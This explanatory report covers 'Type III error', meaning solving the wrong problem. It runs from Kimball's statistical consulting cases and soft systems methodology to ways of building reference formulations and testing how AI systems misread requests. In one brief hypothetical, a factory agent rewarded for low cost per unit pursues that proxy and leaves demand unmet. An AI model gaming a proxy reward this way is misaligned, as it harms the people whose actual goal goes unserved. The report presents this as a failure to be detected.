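# Detecting when an AI system is solving the wrong problem

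## What it means to solve the wrong problem

People can fail by doing a task badly or by doing a different task from the one somebody needed, sometimes without making any mistakes in it. Statisticians, management theorists and operations researchers (who study mathematically how organisations should use their resources) have written about this second kind of failure since the 1950s, often calling it a "Type III error". AI systems can fail this way too. When a person describes a job in a few lines and the system returns something polished, the polish doesn't show whether the system did the job the person had in mind.

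The standard illustration of solving the wrong problem is a slow elevator. Tenants of an office building complain about the wait, and several threaten to break their leases. According to *Are You Solving the Right Problems?* (Wedell-Wedellsborg, 2017), most people who hear the case propose a new elevator, a stronger motor or better control software, while building managers propose mirrors beside the elevator doors. People with something to look at lose track of time, and the complaints fall although the elevator runs no faster. In one of the management theorist Russell Ackoff's tellings, from 1999 and reproduced in *Ackoff’s lift and Rory Sutherland’s fantasy…* (2020), engineers declare the problem unsolvable, a young psychologist from the personnel department suggests the mirrors, and some of the tenants who had complained congratulate the management on the better service. Lecture slides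 from MIT OpenCourseWare place the episode in New York in 1955. None of these tellings includes a count of complaints, and Ackoff's 1978 book files the story under fables, so it explains the idea well but is poor evidence that mirrors reduce complaints.

Versions of the slow-elevator story disagree about whether speed was the wrong problem. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, thinks it was, because the engineers' options (more elevators, faster elevators or computerised control) all cost more than the building's rents can justify. Wedell-Wedellsborg considers the first reading "not necessarily wrong", since a new elevator would probably work. He adds at least one other reading, in which too many people want the elevator at the same hour and the remedy is to stagger lunch breaks. In the version that Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) use in *No Evidence for LLMs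 Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, faster elevators would be unsafe. Speed is thus ruled out by a fact missing from the complaint, either a budget or a safety limit, and without that fact replacing the elevator is a good answer. The answer also depends on whose trouble counts. Mirrors help bored tenants and an owner who wants the complaints to stop, but not a courier who loses ten minutes on every delivery.

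A *problem formulation* is the choice of what to achieve, under which constraints, for whom, and by what measure of success.

### Wrong-problem errors and solution errors

A *wrong-problem error* occurs when the work answers a different problem from the one that needed answering. A *solution error* occurs when the worker understood the problem correctly but did faulty work on it. Work on either the right or the wrong problem can be sound or faulty, and all four combinations occur. In an invented example, the manager of an online shop wants to promise customers a delivery time that the shop will almost always meet, and asks an AI system how long deliveries take.

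| | Sound work | Faulty work |
|---|---|---|
| **Right problem** | The system finds the time within which 95 of every 100 parcels arrived: six days. | The system looks for the same figure but overlooks weekend orders, and reports four days. |
| **Wrong problem** | The system correctly computes the average: three days. A great many parcels then miss the promised date. | The system aims at the average, counts some orders twice, and reports two days. |

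Checking the arithmetic exposes the four-day answer and the two-day answer. It will never expose the three-day answer, because the arithmetic there is correct.

Wedell-Wedellsborg describes a real case. Many children downloaded an app from the children's television channel Nickelodeon, but almost none activated it, because activation required logging in to the household's cable service. The product team treated this as a usability problem and ran hundreds of A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a screen, but none helped. The team then looked at how the children felt and found that being asked for a password made them afraid of getting into trouble. A short video telling them it was fine to ask their parents raised sign-ups tenfold. This is one company's story, told after it had ended well. Unlike the elevator fable, it shows that a team can measure its work carefully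 and repeatedly without discovering that it is solving the wrong problem.

Technical skill can therefore improve results only up to a point. Adams and Hester (2013), in *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches*, describe problem solving as formulation, analysis and solution in series, with only one path on which nothing goes wrong. As a made-up example, if an analyst picks the right problem 80 per cent of the time and solves it correctly in 90 per cent of those cases, 72 per cent of the work comes out right. Flawless technique would raise that only to 80 per cent. Real figures are scarce, and Adams and Hester concede that the chance of a formulation error may be hard to estimate.

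### The history of "Type III error"

Statisticians had long distinguished two errors in hypothesis testing: rejecting a true hypothesis (Type I, a false alarm) and failing to reject a false one (Type II, a miss). Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He called this definition "almost ludicrous", then showed how easily competent people make this error.

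An engineer studying corrosion brought a statistician nineteen numbers, ranging from 25.6 down to 0.7, which he described as a sample of particle sizes. He said his method could not detect anything smaller than 0.7, and he wanted the mean and variance of the whole population, which he assumed followed a normal bell curve. The statistician, who was busy, gave him a reprint on bell curves with one end cut off, which correctly answered the question he had asked. But the engineer had measured his particles by letting them settle in a liquid, a method that gives the percentage of particles larger than a given diameter. The timing of each reading determined the diameter, so the nineteen numbers were settings of the experiment, and the percentages were the data. Analyzing them required a different technique, probit analysis, which fits a curve to percentages. The mistake was discovered only because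 one of the engineer's calculations fell far outside the range of a table in the reprint.

In another of Kimball's cases, a geneticist compared the mutations caused by gamma rays with those caused by neutrons. His neutron beam contained about 7 per cent gamma radiation, so he "corrected" the neutron dose by subtracting 7 per cent, but he still counted the mutations those gamma rays caused. The statistician compared the two series using standard methods. He would have caught the error if he had asked what the geneticist meant by "corrected".

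Kimball blamed poor communication by both clients and statisticians. Clients hold back because they doubt that a statistician will understand the science, or because they think they know enough statistics to formulate the question themselves, and statisticians do not ask questions. One of his cases fits his own label poorly, though. A biometrician tested whether two genetic markers in a virus occurred independently, and ignored the client's passing remark about a second, larger batch of partly counted data. Kimball admits that this was the right answer to the right problem, though not the best one, which makes it a solution error under the definitions above. The same failure to ask questions can lead to either kind of error.

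Nobody could tell Kimball how common such errors were because, as he recognised, only the ones somebody corrects become known. Later figures do not remove this difficulty. In Wedell-Wedellsborg's surveys of 106 senior executives, from 91 organisations in 17 countries, 85 per cent agreed that their organisations were bad at diagnosing problems, but this figure records their opinions rather than how often such errors occur.

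Howard Raiffa, a Harvard economist, took up the idea in his 1968 textbook on decision analysis and admitted that he had solved a wrong problem himself. He credited the idea, from memory, to the statistician John Tukey, and joked that solving the right problem too late might be the error of the fourth kind. Ian Mitroff and Frederick Betz brought the phrase into management research with *Dialectical Decision Theory*, which proposed structured debate to reduce such errors. Meckler and Boal (2020), in *Decision errors, organizational iatrogenesis, and errors of the seventh kind*, name the two as the phrase's originators and date their paper to 1972, fifteen years after Kimball's.

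Kimball treated solving the wrong problem as an event, a mistake that a consultant makes on a particular occasion. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, instead defined the error as a probability, namely the chance that somebody who needed to solve the right problem has solved a wrong one. To make this precise, they considered a set of different ways to represent a situation and asked how the value of the outcome changes from one representation to the next. Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, later applied the definition to scientists who run the wrong experiment, and *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* applied it to business consultants, who each tend to find in a troubled company the problem that their own specialty treats.

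The name has other meanings, which cause confusion. In 1948, before Kimball, the statistician Frederick Mosteller used "error of the third kind" for rejecting a false hypothesis for the wrong reason, as when an analyst correctly concludes that several groups differ but names the wrong one as the highest. In 1966, Henry Kaiser used "Type III" for getting the direction of a difference wrong. In both cases, the analyst is working on the right question. Yet Adams and Hester quote Mosteller's passage and then define Type III error as solving the wrong problem precisely, as if the two ideas were the same. The higher-numbered types are even more confusing. Adams and Hester use "Type IV" for a wrong action after a correct analysis, while Meckler and Boal use it for an "innovation error".

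### Splitting the loss

A probability treats the wrong problem as all or nothing. In practice one formulation can be slightly off and cost almost nothing, while another ruins the work, so it helps to measure the damage. Let C(*x*) be the cost of an answer *x*, always reckoned by the *right* problem. Write *r* for the best answer to the right problem, *a* for the best answer to the problem that the worker adopted, and *g* for the answer actually given. Then

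C(*g*) − C(*r*) = [C(*a*) − C(*r*)] + [C(*g*) − C(*a*)].

The left side is the total loss. The first bracket is the *formulation loss*, which results from adopting the wrong problem, even if everything afterwards goes perfectly. The second is the *solution loss*, which results from faulty work on the adopted problem.

In this invented example, a factory needs 1,200 units. Its regular shifts can make 1,000 for 10 each. Overtime can supply the rest for 12 each, and an outside firm can supply them for 20. A planner asks an AI system for the cheapest plan but forgets to mention overtime. The system also orders 25 units too many from the outside firm, and surplus units are worth nothing.

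| Plan | Regular | Overtime | Outsourced | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the right problem | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 12,400 |
| Best for the problem as stated | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 14,000 |
| Plan the system gave | 1,000 | 0 | 225 | 14,500 |

The formulation loss is 14,000 − 12,400 = 1,600, and the solution loss is 14,500 − 14,000 = 500. A reviewer who knows only the planner's request will find the solution loss but miss the formulation loss, which is about three quarters of the total loss.

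It is essential to calculate every plan's cost from the right problem. Suppose the planner had mentioned overtime but misquoted the outside firm's price as 11. The system would have outsourced 200 units and reported a total cost of 12,200, when the plan would really have cost 14,000. The reported total is lower than the true cost of even the cheapest plan.

The statistician George Box drew a well-known earlier version of this distinction. He spoke of a big approximation, between the problem one wants to solve and the problem one writes down, and a small approximation in solving the written problem. Tukey preferred a rough answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one. David Hand, also a statistician, has said that such statements never entirely convinced him, and the factory example suggests a reason for doubt. If the system is given the right problem but carelessly orders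 150 surplus units on overtime, its plan costs 14,200, which is more than the 14,000 cost of the exact answer to the wrong problem. Which error matters more depends on their sizes.

The two numbers can mislead when errors cancel. If the planner asks for 1,300 units by mistake and the system drops 100 overtime units by mistake, the factory gets the 1,200 it needs for 12,400. The formulation loss is 1,200, the solution loss is minus 1,200, and the total is zero, but the errors may not offset each other next month. Kimball called this a "false positive", in which someone solves the wrong problem incorrectly and happens to reach the answer that the real problem needed. A negative solution loss is the sign of this, and a reviewer who computes only the total will miss it.

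The two losses are also less separate than the equation suggests. The 25 surplus units cost 500 because they came from the outside firm. The same mistake in a plan that used overtime would have cost 300. So 200 of the "solution" loss is due to the missing overtime, and the split is not an exact division of blame. The formulation loss can also depend on how the system breaks a tie. If two outside firms both charge 20 but only one delivers on time, the stated problem has two equally good answers, and the loss depends on which one the system picks. Some losses also have no number until somebody supplies a price. If a planner asks for 1,000 units instead of 1,200, the plan is cheap but leaves 200 units of demand unmet, and someone has to decide what that shortfall costs.

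Most seriously, the calculation depends on someone knowing what the right problem is. That person needs a *reference formulation*, which is a statement of the right problem (or a set of acceptable statements) against which to judge a system's reading. One is easy to write for the factory, but in the elevator lobby the owner and the courier would write different ones. Problem structuring methods are facilitated procedures for reaching agreement in such situations. Without some agreed stopping point, anyone can accuse any piece of work of addressing the wrong problem. Raiffa (1982), in *Policy Analysis*, recalls a sensible seminar on where New York City should put its firehouses. A critic objected that the real problem was how to prevent fires, which made it a problem of housing. Others traced it to the distribution of income, and from there to the economic system. Raiffa thought an analyst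 could err just as badly by drawing the problem too narrowly, and advised redrawing its boundary repeatedly during the analysis.

### Where the wrong problem gets in

The AI systems in this report are mostly built on *language models*, programs trained on very large amounts of text to respond to written input with text. A chatbot is a language model that answers in conversation. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, it might open the factory's stock records, run the calculation and place the orders. A chatbot's user sees the answer before acting on it, but an agent may have taken ten more steps based on a misunderstanding before anyone checks its work.

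Shin and colleagues tested whether a language model helps people formulate problems better. They gave design problems to 280 people with design experience, some working alone and others with GPT-4o, the best public model when the experiment ran in August 2024. The problem statements people produced with the model were no more novel or useful than those people produced alone. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The experiment also tested the model only as a helper. When a person hands over the whole task, the wrong problem can be introduced at three points.

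The person may misstate the problem, as did the planner who forgot overtime and the geneticist who corrected his dose. Technical support staff see one version of this so often that they call it the XY problem. A customer wants to achieve Y, has decided that X is the way to do it, and asks only about X. A system that follows such a request exactly has not misread it. Whether the system should have noticed that something was missing is a separate question, and a factory plan with no mention of overtime might well have prompted it to ask.

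The system may misread a request that was adequate. For example, a planner might write "overtime is available at 12", meaning the price, and the system might read 12 as an hour of the day and leave overtime out of the costs. The plan then comes out at 14,000, just as it did when the planner forgot. Someone has to check the request to see whose error it was, because the plan looks the same in both cases.

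A system may also read the request correctly but pursue a different target. This is often a *proxy target*, a measurable quantity that a system pursues in place of the thing wanted. Suppose the factory's agent was trained with rewards for a low cost per unit. It might make only 1,000 units, at an average cost of 10 instead of the right plan's 10.33, and leave the factory 200 units short. People do this as well. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* accuses many statisticians of replacing the researcher's actual question with one that is mathematically easier to handle. It does not accept the complexity of the real world as a general excuse, since standard methods could have dealt with some of the neglected questions.

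## Establishing what the right problem is

When people want different things, as the building's owner and the courier do, a reviewer has no grounds for saying that any remedy solves the wrong problem until someone decides whose wants count.

Operations researchers have worked on ways to establish what the right problem is since the 1970s. Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, describe the resulting problem structuring methods as rigorous but not mathematical. In workshops, the people concerned draw diagrams of the situation as each sees it and negotiate what to do. The workshops take time and make most sense when the parties disagree about objectives but must agree before anyone can act.

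### Soft systems methodology

Peter Checkland and his colleagues at Lancaster University began with systems engineering, in which an engineer names a system, defines its objectives and designs it to meet them. This worked badly in organisations whose members did not share objectives. *Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland and Poulter, 2010) describes the approach that replaced it. People find out about a situation, build several models of what somebody might be trying to achieve in it, compare the models with what happens, and look for changes they can live with.

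One of their examples is a school that has overspent its budget for a year or two. The county education authority's catering company provides the lunches, on a contract that comes up for renewal every year. One of the company's employees is leaving to start a rival firm and tells the new headteacher that she could save money by switching to it. The staff are divided. Some parents want more nutritious food, provided it costs no more, and the pupils like burgers and chips. The chairman of the governors, who runs a catering company himself, thinks the school should run the lunches itself at a profit.

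The investigators first draw all this as a *rich picture*, a rough sketch of the people, their relationships and their worries. They show it to the people in it and ask what is wrong or missing. They also list the *issue owners*, anyone who cares about the situation or would be affected by the outcome. The headteacher belongs on that list, but Checkland and Poulter insist that the person who commissioned a study should never be the only one on it. They recall a senior manager at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who instead saw the analyst as serving a decision-maker who legitimately holds power. An analyst who took that view at the school might never speak to a parent.

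The investigators also note who holds power. At one consultancy, managers who had known the late founder, Tom, had more influence than those who had not, and only changes they supported were likely to happen. At the school, the chairman can influence the decision and may have a commercial interest in it.

Checkland and Poulter leave the school there, and what follows is an invented continuation. The next step is to write *root definitions*. Each describes one purposeful activity from one point of view, in the form "do P, by Q, in order to help achieve R". Here are two for the same lunches:

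- **Budget definition:** a system to earn a surplus from school lunches, by selling popular dishes for more than they cost, in order to reduce the school's overspending.
- **Health definition:** a system to give pupils a nutritious lunch that they will eat, by improving the recipes at today's prices, in order to improve their health.

The CATWOE checklist exposes what each definition takes for granted. Many people start with T and W and fill in the rest afterwards.

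| | Budget definition | Health definition |
|---|---|---|
| **C**ustomers: who benefits or suffers | The school as a whole; pupils who pay | Pupils, including those who would rather have burgers |
| **A**ctors: who does the work | The caterer's staff | The cooks, and teachers who supervise lunch |
| **T**ransformation: what changes into what | Lunches that earn nothing become lunches that earn a surplus | Hungry pupils become pupils who have eaten a nutritious lunch |
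| **W**orldview: the belief that gives the activity its point | A school may run lunches as a business | Feeding children well is part of a school's job |
| **O**wners: who could stop or change it | The governors | The governors |
| **E**nvironment: what it must accept as given | Pupils' tastes; food law | Parents' refusal to pay more; the size of the kitchen |

Checkland and Poulter add three criteria of performance. *Efficacy* is whether the transformation happens, *efficiency* is whether it uses as few resources as possible, and *effectiveness* is whether it serves the longer-term aim. A pill may cure a headache (efficacy) at a high price (poor efficiency) while hiding a serious illness (poor effectiveness). Efficacy means a surplus under the budget definition and pupils eating nutritious lunches under the health definition. A kitchen that served 800 excellent salads and threw most of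 them away would fail under the health definition.

Suppose the school has 800 pupils and two offers. The new firm would sell burgers and chips every day and leave the school £15,000 a year, but only 100 pupils a day would eat a lunch that met a reasonable nutritional standard. The county would change its menu and leave no surplus, but 450 pupils a day would eat such a lunch. The new firm is better by the budget definition, and the county is better by the health definition. If the headteacher asked an AI system for "the best caterer", it could recommend either one without making a mistake in its work. Nobody could say whether it had solved the wrong problem without first choosing between the definitions or reconciling them.

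Each definition then becomes an *activity model*, a diagram of the seven or so activities that would have to happen for the definition to come true, with arrows where one depends on another. The health model might include agreeing on a standard, finding dishes that meet it and that pupils like, costing them, serving them, and checking what comes back on the plates. Every phrase in the definition should lead to something in the model, and every activity should trace back to the definition. Two competent people can still draw different models from the same sentence, so Checkland and Poulter call a good model "defensible" rather than "correct". A common mistake is to model what already happens, as the manager of one distribution department kept doing. Nobody can learn anything by comparing such a model with the department.

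The investigators go through the models and ask of each activity whether it happens now, who does it, and how else someone might do it. They use the models to raise questions, not as ideals for the school to live up to. Some of the answers are plain facts, such as that nobody at the school checks the plates. The budget model includes finding out what lunches contribute to the overspending, and when the school's accountant looks, she finds that the catering account breaks even. This rules out the claim that the county's catering caused the overspending, but not the budget definition, since a surplus from lunches would help to fill the gap whatever had caused it.

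The discussion should produce an *accommodation*, a version of the situation that people who still disagree can live with. Checkland and Poulter complain that much of the writing about their method confuses accommodation with consensus, which they think is rare except on trivial matters. During the British coal strikes of the 1970s, the two sides continued to disagree about pay, but neither would accept flooded pits, so members of the striking union went down every mine daily to keep the pumps running. Any change also has to be "culturally feasible", meaning possible for these particular people with their history.

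At the school, the parties might agree to renew the county's contract for one year, with healthier food at today's prices and burgers on Fridays. After that, the school would invite competing offers, all of which would have to meet the same nutritional standard, and would keep any surplus. The chairman would still think lunches should make money, and some parents would still object to the burgers, but the school would have agreed conditions for judging a recommendation.

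### Cognitive mapping and the Strategic Choice Approach

Soft systems methodology suits people who disagree about what an activity is for, but its models are deliberately one-sided and don't represent any actual person's views. Colin Eden's Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA) starts from those views. A facilitator interviews each person separately and draws a *cognitive map* of their claims, written as short phrases with arrows from causes to consequences. In the chairman's map, "school runs its own lunches" leads to "surplus" and then to "balanced budget". In a parent's map, the same phrase might lead to "cheaper ingredients" and then to "worse diet".

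The facilitator merges the maps and brings the group together to work on the result. Phrases at the ends of the arrows tend to be goals, and phrases at the beginnings tend to be options. In *Messy methods*, a student thesis on such methods, Veltman singles out SODA's emphasis on negotiation and notes that one person can also use it alone. SODA suits a fairly small group whose members each understand part of the situation and will need to commit to the eventual decision. Separate interviews also let junior staff speak before the chairman does.

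John Friend's Strategic Choice Approach, which grew out of planning, suits people who face several connected decisions and a deadline. They list the decisions, mark which ones affect each other, list the options for each, and strike out combinations that cannot work. The school has three possible providers (the county, the new firm or its own kitchen), two menus and two price levels, which makes twelve combinations. Parents will not accept higher prices, which rules out six. If the new firm cannot cook the healthier menu at today's prices, that rules out one more and leaves five.

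The group then sorts its doubts by what would settle them. If the doubt concerns facts, such as what the new firm would charge, somebody can get a quotation. If it concerns values, such as how much surplus would justify a worse menu, the governors have to decide. If it concerns other people's decisions, such as whether the county will keep providing meals, somebody should talk to the county. The group ends up with a list of what to do now, what to find out and what to leave for later. This sorting is useful to anyone writing a reference formulation, because research can't settle a doubt about values.

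### How groups narrow the problem too early

The departing employee's offer to save money on lunches reached the headteacher before anyone had asked what was wrong with them. The offer implied that the problem was their cost. *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation* (Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, 2012) explains that proposing a solution this early is risky because every solution implies a formulation of the problem, so the person proposing it can confine the discussion to formulations that favour it.

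Self-interest is only part of their explanation. Companies give difficult problems to mixed teams because no single person knows enough, but these teams tend to discuss what all their members already know, because knowledge that only one member has is harder to explain and follow. Like consultants, members also see the problem through their own specialty, and often describe it in terms that others do not use. Baer and colleagues cite a 1958 study in which 83 per cent of sales executives named sales as a company's most important problem, against 29 per cent of executives from other departments. When members also want different things, they may hold back information that would hurt their case, and colleagues who notice begin to do the same. This may be why studies of mixed management teams do not consistently find that they perform better.

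The remedy that Baer and colleagues propose is *collaborative structured inquiry*, which keeps symptoms, causes and solutions apart:

1. The group takes the symptom that started the inquiry and looks for others that go with it. The facilitator forbids any talk of causes or solutions.
2. Each member writes a list alone. Members then read out one item at a time in turn, and the group discusses every item until it agrees to keep or drop it.
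3. The group does the same for causes, still without discussing solutions. Each cause that could explain a symptom is one formulation of the problem.
4. The group sends both lists to people outside it, who add what is missing and supply evidence.

Writing separately makes members commit to what they know before others influence them, and they find it harder to fight for their departments over a list of symptoms than over a list of remedies. Requiring everyone to agree is more questionable. Baer and colleagues prefer unanimity to majority voting because a majority may compromise before it has heard everything. But unanimity gives each member a veto, and a chairman who runs a catering company could use his to strike out an inconvenient cause. Sending the lists to outsiders partly guards against this.

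*Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* recommends nearly the opposite grouping. For the elevator problem, its method would have divided fifteen to twenty people into one group of engineers, one of psychologists and one of hotel guests, so that each group produced a sharply different definition. The groups would then debate, and representatives would meet to combine the definitions or choose one. This brings out differences that a mixed team might smooth over, though combining the definitions is probably the hardest step, according to the paper.

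Baer and colleagues judge the result by its *comprehensiveness*, which grows with the number of relevant formulations the group finds. A formulation is relevant if it explains at least one symptom and does not imply symptoms that nobody observes. For example, if the county's catering had caused the school's overspending, the catering account would show a loss, and it doesn't. The measure is sensible for a group at work, but it rests on the assumption that a longer list is more likely to contain the real cause, which even a long list may omit.

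Baer and colleagues cite a 1981 study of 33 cases in large American companies, which found that 75 per cent of the problems that went through problem solving had to return to formulation. Some of them must have returned because people had made mistakes in formulating them, but others may have returned because people had learned something they could not have known at the start. The 75 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often early narrowing led people to solve the wrong problem.

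Baer and colleagues mostly set individual biases aside, on the assumption that a mixed team dilutes them. Cummings and Nickerson (2024), in *A Protocol Mechanism for Solving the "Right" Strategic Problem*, focus on the individual. They use dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, to hypothesize when Type III errors are likely in strategic decisions. From these hypotheses they derive three criteria for a protocol to reduce such errors, and they illustrate one protocol with a case study. A case study can show that people are able to follow a protocol, but later research would have to test whether they then make fewer errors. Cummings and Nickerson present their work as a basis for that research.

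### Evidence that the methods work

These methods have been used widely but have hardly been tested. Checkland and Poulter draw on more than a hundred of their own studies. They require only that an outsider can reconstruct how the investigators reached their conclusions, which they acknowledge is a weaker standard than repeating an experiment. It also cannot show what the same people would have decided in an ordinary meeting. *Reflections on the value of problem structuring workshops* reviews 21 uses of another method, Journey Making, with 16 organisations, and acknowledges that the benefits are vague and the evidence is often anecdotal. Baer and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that structured inquiry has succeeded in several organisations, but they do not report that evidence, and they call for proper studies.

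Few studies compare using problem structuring methods with not using them. Lami and Tavella (2019), in *On the usefulness of soft OR models in decision making*, compared workshops that used these methods with workshops that the participants organised themselves. The study was exploratory and quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups could account for some of the results. The participants were also master's students, who have less at stake than a head of department. Franco notes in *Problem Structuring Methods as Intervention Tools* that most uses have involved teams whose members answer to a common authority and can act on what they recommend. The school's parents and the county caterers do not fit that description. *Assessing the impact of problem structuring methods in multi-organizational settings* reports an apparently positive effect among separate organisations, but it covers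 only one case.

Veltman finds a "modest, tentative case" for positive effects in the research on team decision support, and few systematic evaluations. The thesis also discusses a 2022 study by de Gooyert and colleagues, who found large differences between workshops and suggested that such facilitated work is prone to false consensus. That possibility is the most worrying one for anyone building a reference formulation, because if the participants only seem to agree, a tester will mark answers right or wrong by a standard that nobody holds. An easy precaution is to have each participant write down privately, after the workshop, what the group decided, and then compare the notes.

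Some of the methods' originators doubt that better evidence is possible. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a 1990 book in which Checkland and Jim Scholes argued that measuring value is unlikely to mean much when every situation is unique. This is fair for a single workshop, which nobody can repeat under the same conditions without the method, but it is less convincing for a hundred workshops, where researchers could compare how often groups with and without a method later had to reconsider what the problem was. In the meantime, a modest but good reason to use these methods is that they get disagreements onto paper, and anyone can check whether they have done that.

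### The objection that no right problem exists

In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that the problems of social policy are *wicked*. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because nobody can describe it fully without already having some solution in mind. Baer and colleagues quote the pair's remark that "the formulation of a [complex] problem is the problem". Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Answers to these problems can be better or worse, but not true or false.

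Ackoff similarly held that managers face *messes*, groups of troubles that affect one another, and that people extract problems from these messes by analysis. Dunn shows how much their analyses can differ. One person attributes pollution to the pursuit of profit, another to managers seeking promotion (who pollute under socialism too), and a third to consumers who want powerful cars and air travel. Checkland distrusts even the word "problem" because it suggests a solution that would end the trouble for good, which he and Poulter call a mirage. If these views are right, a tester who says a system solved the wrong problem is only preferring one point of view to another.

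The objection is strong against anyone who claims to have the one true formulation, but a tester only needs to know which formulations are acceptable, and even a wicked problem has some that are not. The claim that county catering caused the overspending fails on the facts. "Feed the pupils as cheaply as possible, whatever the food is like" fails because the parents and the headteacher would refuse it. Checkland's own method depends on such refusals, because it has people look for a version of the situation they could live with, which is possible only if there are versions they would reject. The missing stopping rule is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because somebody with the authority can declare a formulation good enough for now and put a date on it.

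The person named as the problem's owner may be mistaken or self-interested, so their verdict on a system may be unfair. A tester should therefore also record who disagreed and about what, so that a system that takes the losing side of a live dispute does not get the same mark as one that misunderstood the request entirely. Not every request is a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no definitive formulation. Checkland and Poulter accept that a standard algorithm may help with finding a site for a warehouse, although they warn that people may choose the site for other reasons.

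No test can remove all doubt about whether a system is solving the wrong problem. Mitroff and Silvers (2009), in *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, argue that people can never be sure they are working on the wrong problem, although definite signals can suggest it. One of their examples is American health care, which pursues the most advanced technology without ensuring good care for the largest number of people. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* similarly concludes that no statistic can identify the correct definition of a problem, and that people can only estimate the likelihood that theirs is wrong. A verdict of "wrong problem" therefore means that an answer falls outside what certain people accepted on a certain date.

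### The form of a reference formulation

For the school, a reference formulation might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and date | Which caterer to use once the county's extra year ends; agreed on 3 March |
| Owner of the decision | The headteacher |
| People consulted | Governors, staff, parents, pupils, the county |
| Acceptable formulations | (a) Get as many pupils as possible to eat a nutritious lunch. (b) Earn the largest surplus from lunches that all meet the nutritional standard. |
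| Constraints, and where they come from | No price rise (parents); every lunch on the regular menu meets the standard, burgers on Fridays excepted (March agreement) |
| Measures of success | For (a), pupils per day who eat a lunch that meets the standard; for (b), yearly surplus |
| Rejected formulations, and why | Cut costs whatever the food is like (parents and headteacher refuse). Replace the county because it caused the overspending (the accounts show otherwise). |
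| Open disagreements | The chairman prefers (b) and most parents prefer (a); the headteacher has not ruled |

The burger exception belongs in the table because someone who knew only the general rule would mark a Friday burger as an error. Formulation (b) needs the same exception, which shows how easily the parts of such a table become inconsistent. A second reader should check them against each other.

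A system that ranks the offers by price alone is solving a version of the problem that the school has rejected. Recommending the offer that maximises the surplus within the standard is acceptable, even though most parents would have preferred something else. If a system picks (a) or (b) without mentioning that the choice is open, the tester can note the omission separately from the verdict.

A set of acceptable formulations that is too wide lets every answer pass, while one that is too narrow rejects good ideas. For the office building, a tester whose reference formulation listed only "shorten the wait" would have marked the mirrors as an error. The tester therefore needs a way to handle answers that nobody foresaw, such as a proposal to share a kitchen with the school next door. The owner should rule on these from a one-sentence statement of the problem the answer addresses, without seeing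 the answer itself, since a polished report can persuade people that its question was the one they had all along. For the same reason, the owner should approve the table before anyone runs the system, and the system under test should have no part in writing it. Each ruling then goes into the table with its date and applies to later answers of the same kind.

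## Deciding which kind of error a failed piece of work contains

A tester can use a reference formulation to see that an answer has failed, but still has to find out why. A system that misunderstood the request needs a better brief or a chance to ask questions, while one that understood it but made a mistake in the work needs better technique or more checking. The four procedures below help tell these cases apart. They are listed roughly in order of the effort they take, assuming the reference formulation already exists.

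### Look for the problem that the answer solves

The procedure that requires the least work is for one reader to spend a few minutes asking which problem the output would solve correctly. The three-day answer that the online shop's manager received is exactly right as an average, and people often want averages, so this looks like a wrong-problem error.

Every answer is correct for some problem, so the reader should accept a candidate problem only if somebody could plausibly have meant it. The four-day answer, which came from overlooking weekend orders, is correct for 95 per cent of weekday orders, but nobody would use that figure for a promise to all customers. The reader should also look at how the system described its task. If it wrote "all orders" and then dropped the weekend, it made a mistake while solving the right problem, whereas if it wrote "weekday orders", it chose a different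 problem. If it wrote neither, the answer alone may not show which error it made.

### Run the work again with the reference formulation

The tester can also give the system the reference formulation along with the request and run it again. Work that now succeeds had failed on formulation. Over a whole set of tasks, let U be the success rate on the requests as given and C the success rate with the formulation supplied. The failures then split as

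1 − U = (C − U) + (1 − C).

C − U is the share of tasks that fail because of faulty formulation, and 1 − C is the share that fail because of faulty solving. These shares count failures, whereas the loss split in the first section weights failures by the loss each one causes. If U is 40 per cent and C is 70 per cent, the system fails on 60 tasks in every 100, 30 from formulation and 30 from solving. A developer who improved only the system's technique would be working on half of the failures.

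The split understates how often the system misreads. Some runs contain both errors, and these are counted under 1 − C because they still fail after the tester corrects the misreading. The multiplication used for the analyst in the first section gives a rough estimate of their number. If *f* is the chance of reading a request correctly, C is the same for every request, and no answer to a wrong problem ever passes, then U = *f* × C, and *f* is 0.40 / 0.70, or about 57 per cent. The system therefore misreads about 43 per cent of the requests, but supplying the formulation corrects the result for only 30 per cent, because the system would fail the other 13 per cent even with it.

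C − U is also a net figure. For example, 34 tasks may have gone from failure to success and 4 from success to failure, either by chance or because the longer text distracted the system. The tester should therefore keep the results for each task.

The more serious bias is that a supplied formulation may hint at the solution. Telling the factory's system that overtime costs 12 a unit states the problem, while telling it to fill the gap with overtime gives the answer. Sometimes stating the problem also suggests the solution. If Kimball's engineer had explained that the percentages were his data and the nineteen numbers only settings, a good statistician would have thought of probit analysis almost at once. Hints raise C, so too many failures are attributed to formulation. One control is to supply formulations for some requests that were already complete. Those requests lacked nothing, so if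 success on them rises by 8 points, about 8 of the 30 points above may come from help with the solving. A system may also misread the supplied formulation, which biases the split the other way.

### Find the first error in the record

A reader who knows the reference formulation can go through the record of an agent's steps from the beginning and mark the first one that is wrong. If that step interprets the request or sets the target, the failure began with formulation. The first error matters most because later ones may just be consequences of it. For example, once the factory's system has left out overtime, every cost it calculates is wrong, even though it made only one mistake.

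Classifying the error takes a skilled reader and sometimes hours of work. The first error may be harmless, or the system may correct it later, and a language model's written reasoning is not always what produced its answer. The problem the system is solving can also change partway through. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes agents that turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. In a run on four theorems, the agents logged 16 issues that called for revisions. Most of the repairs corrected "blueprint drift", where statements in the working plan had become false or no longer matched the paper's. A reader who read only the start of such a record would find the task stated correctly.

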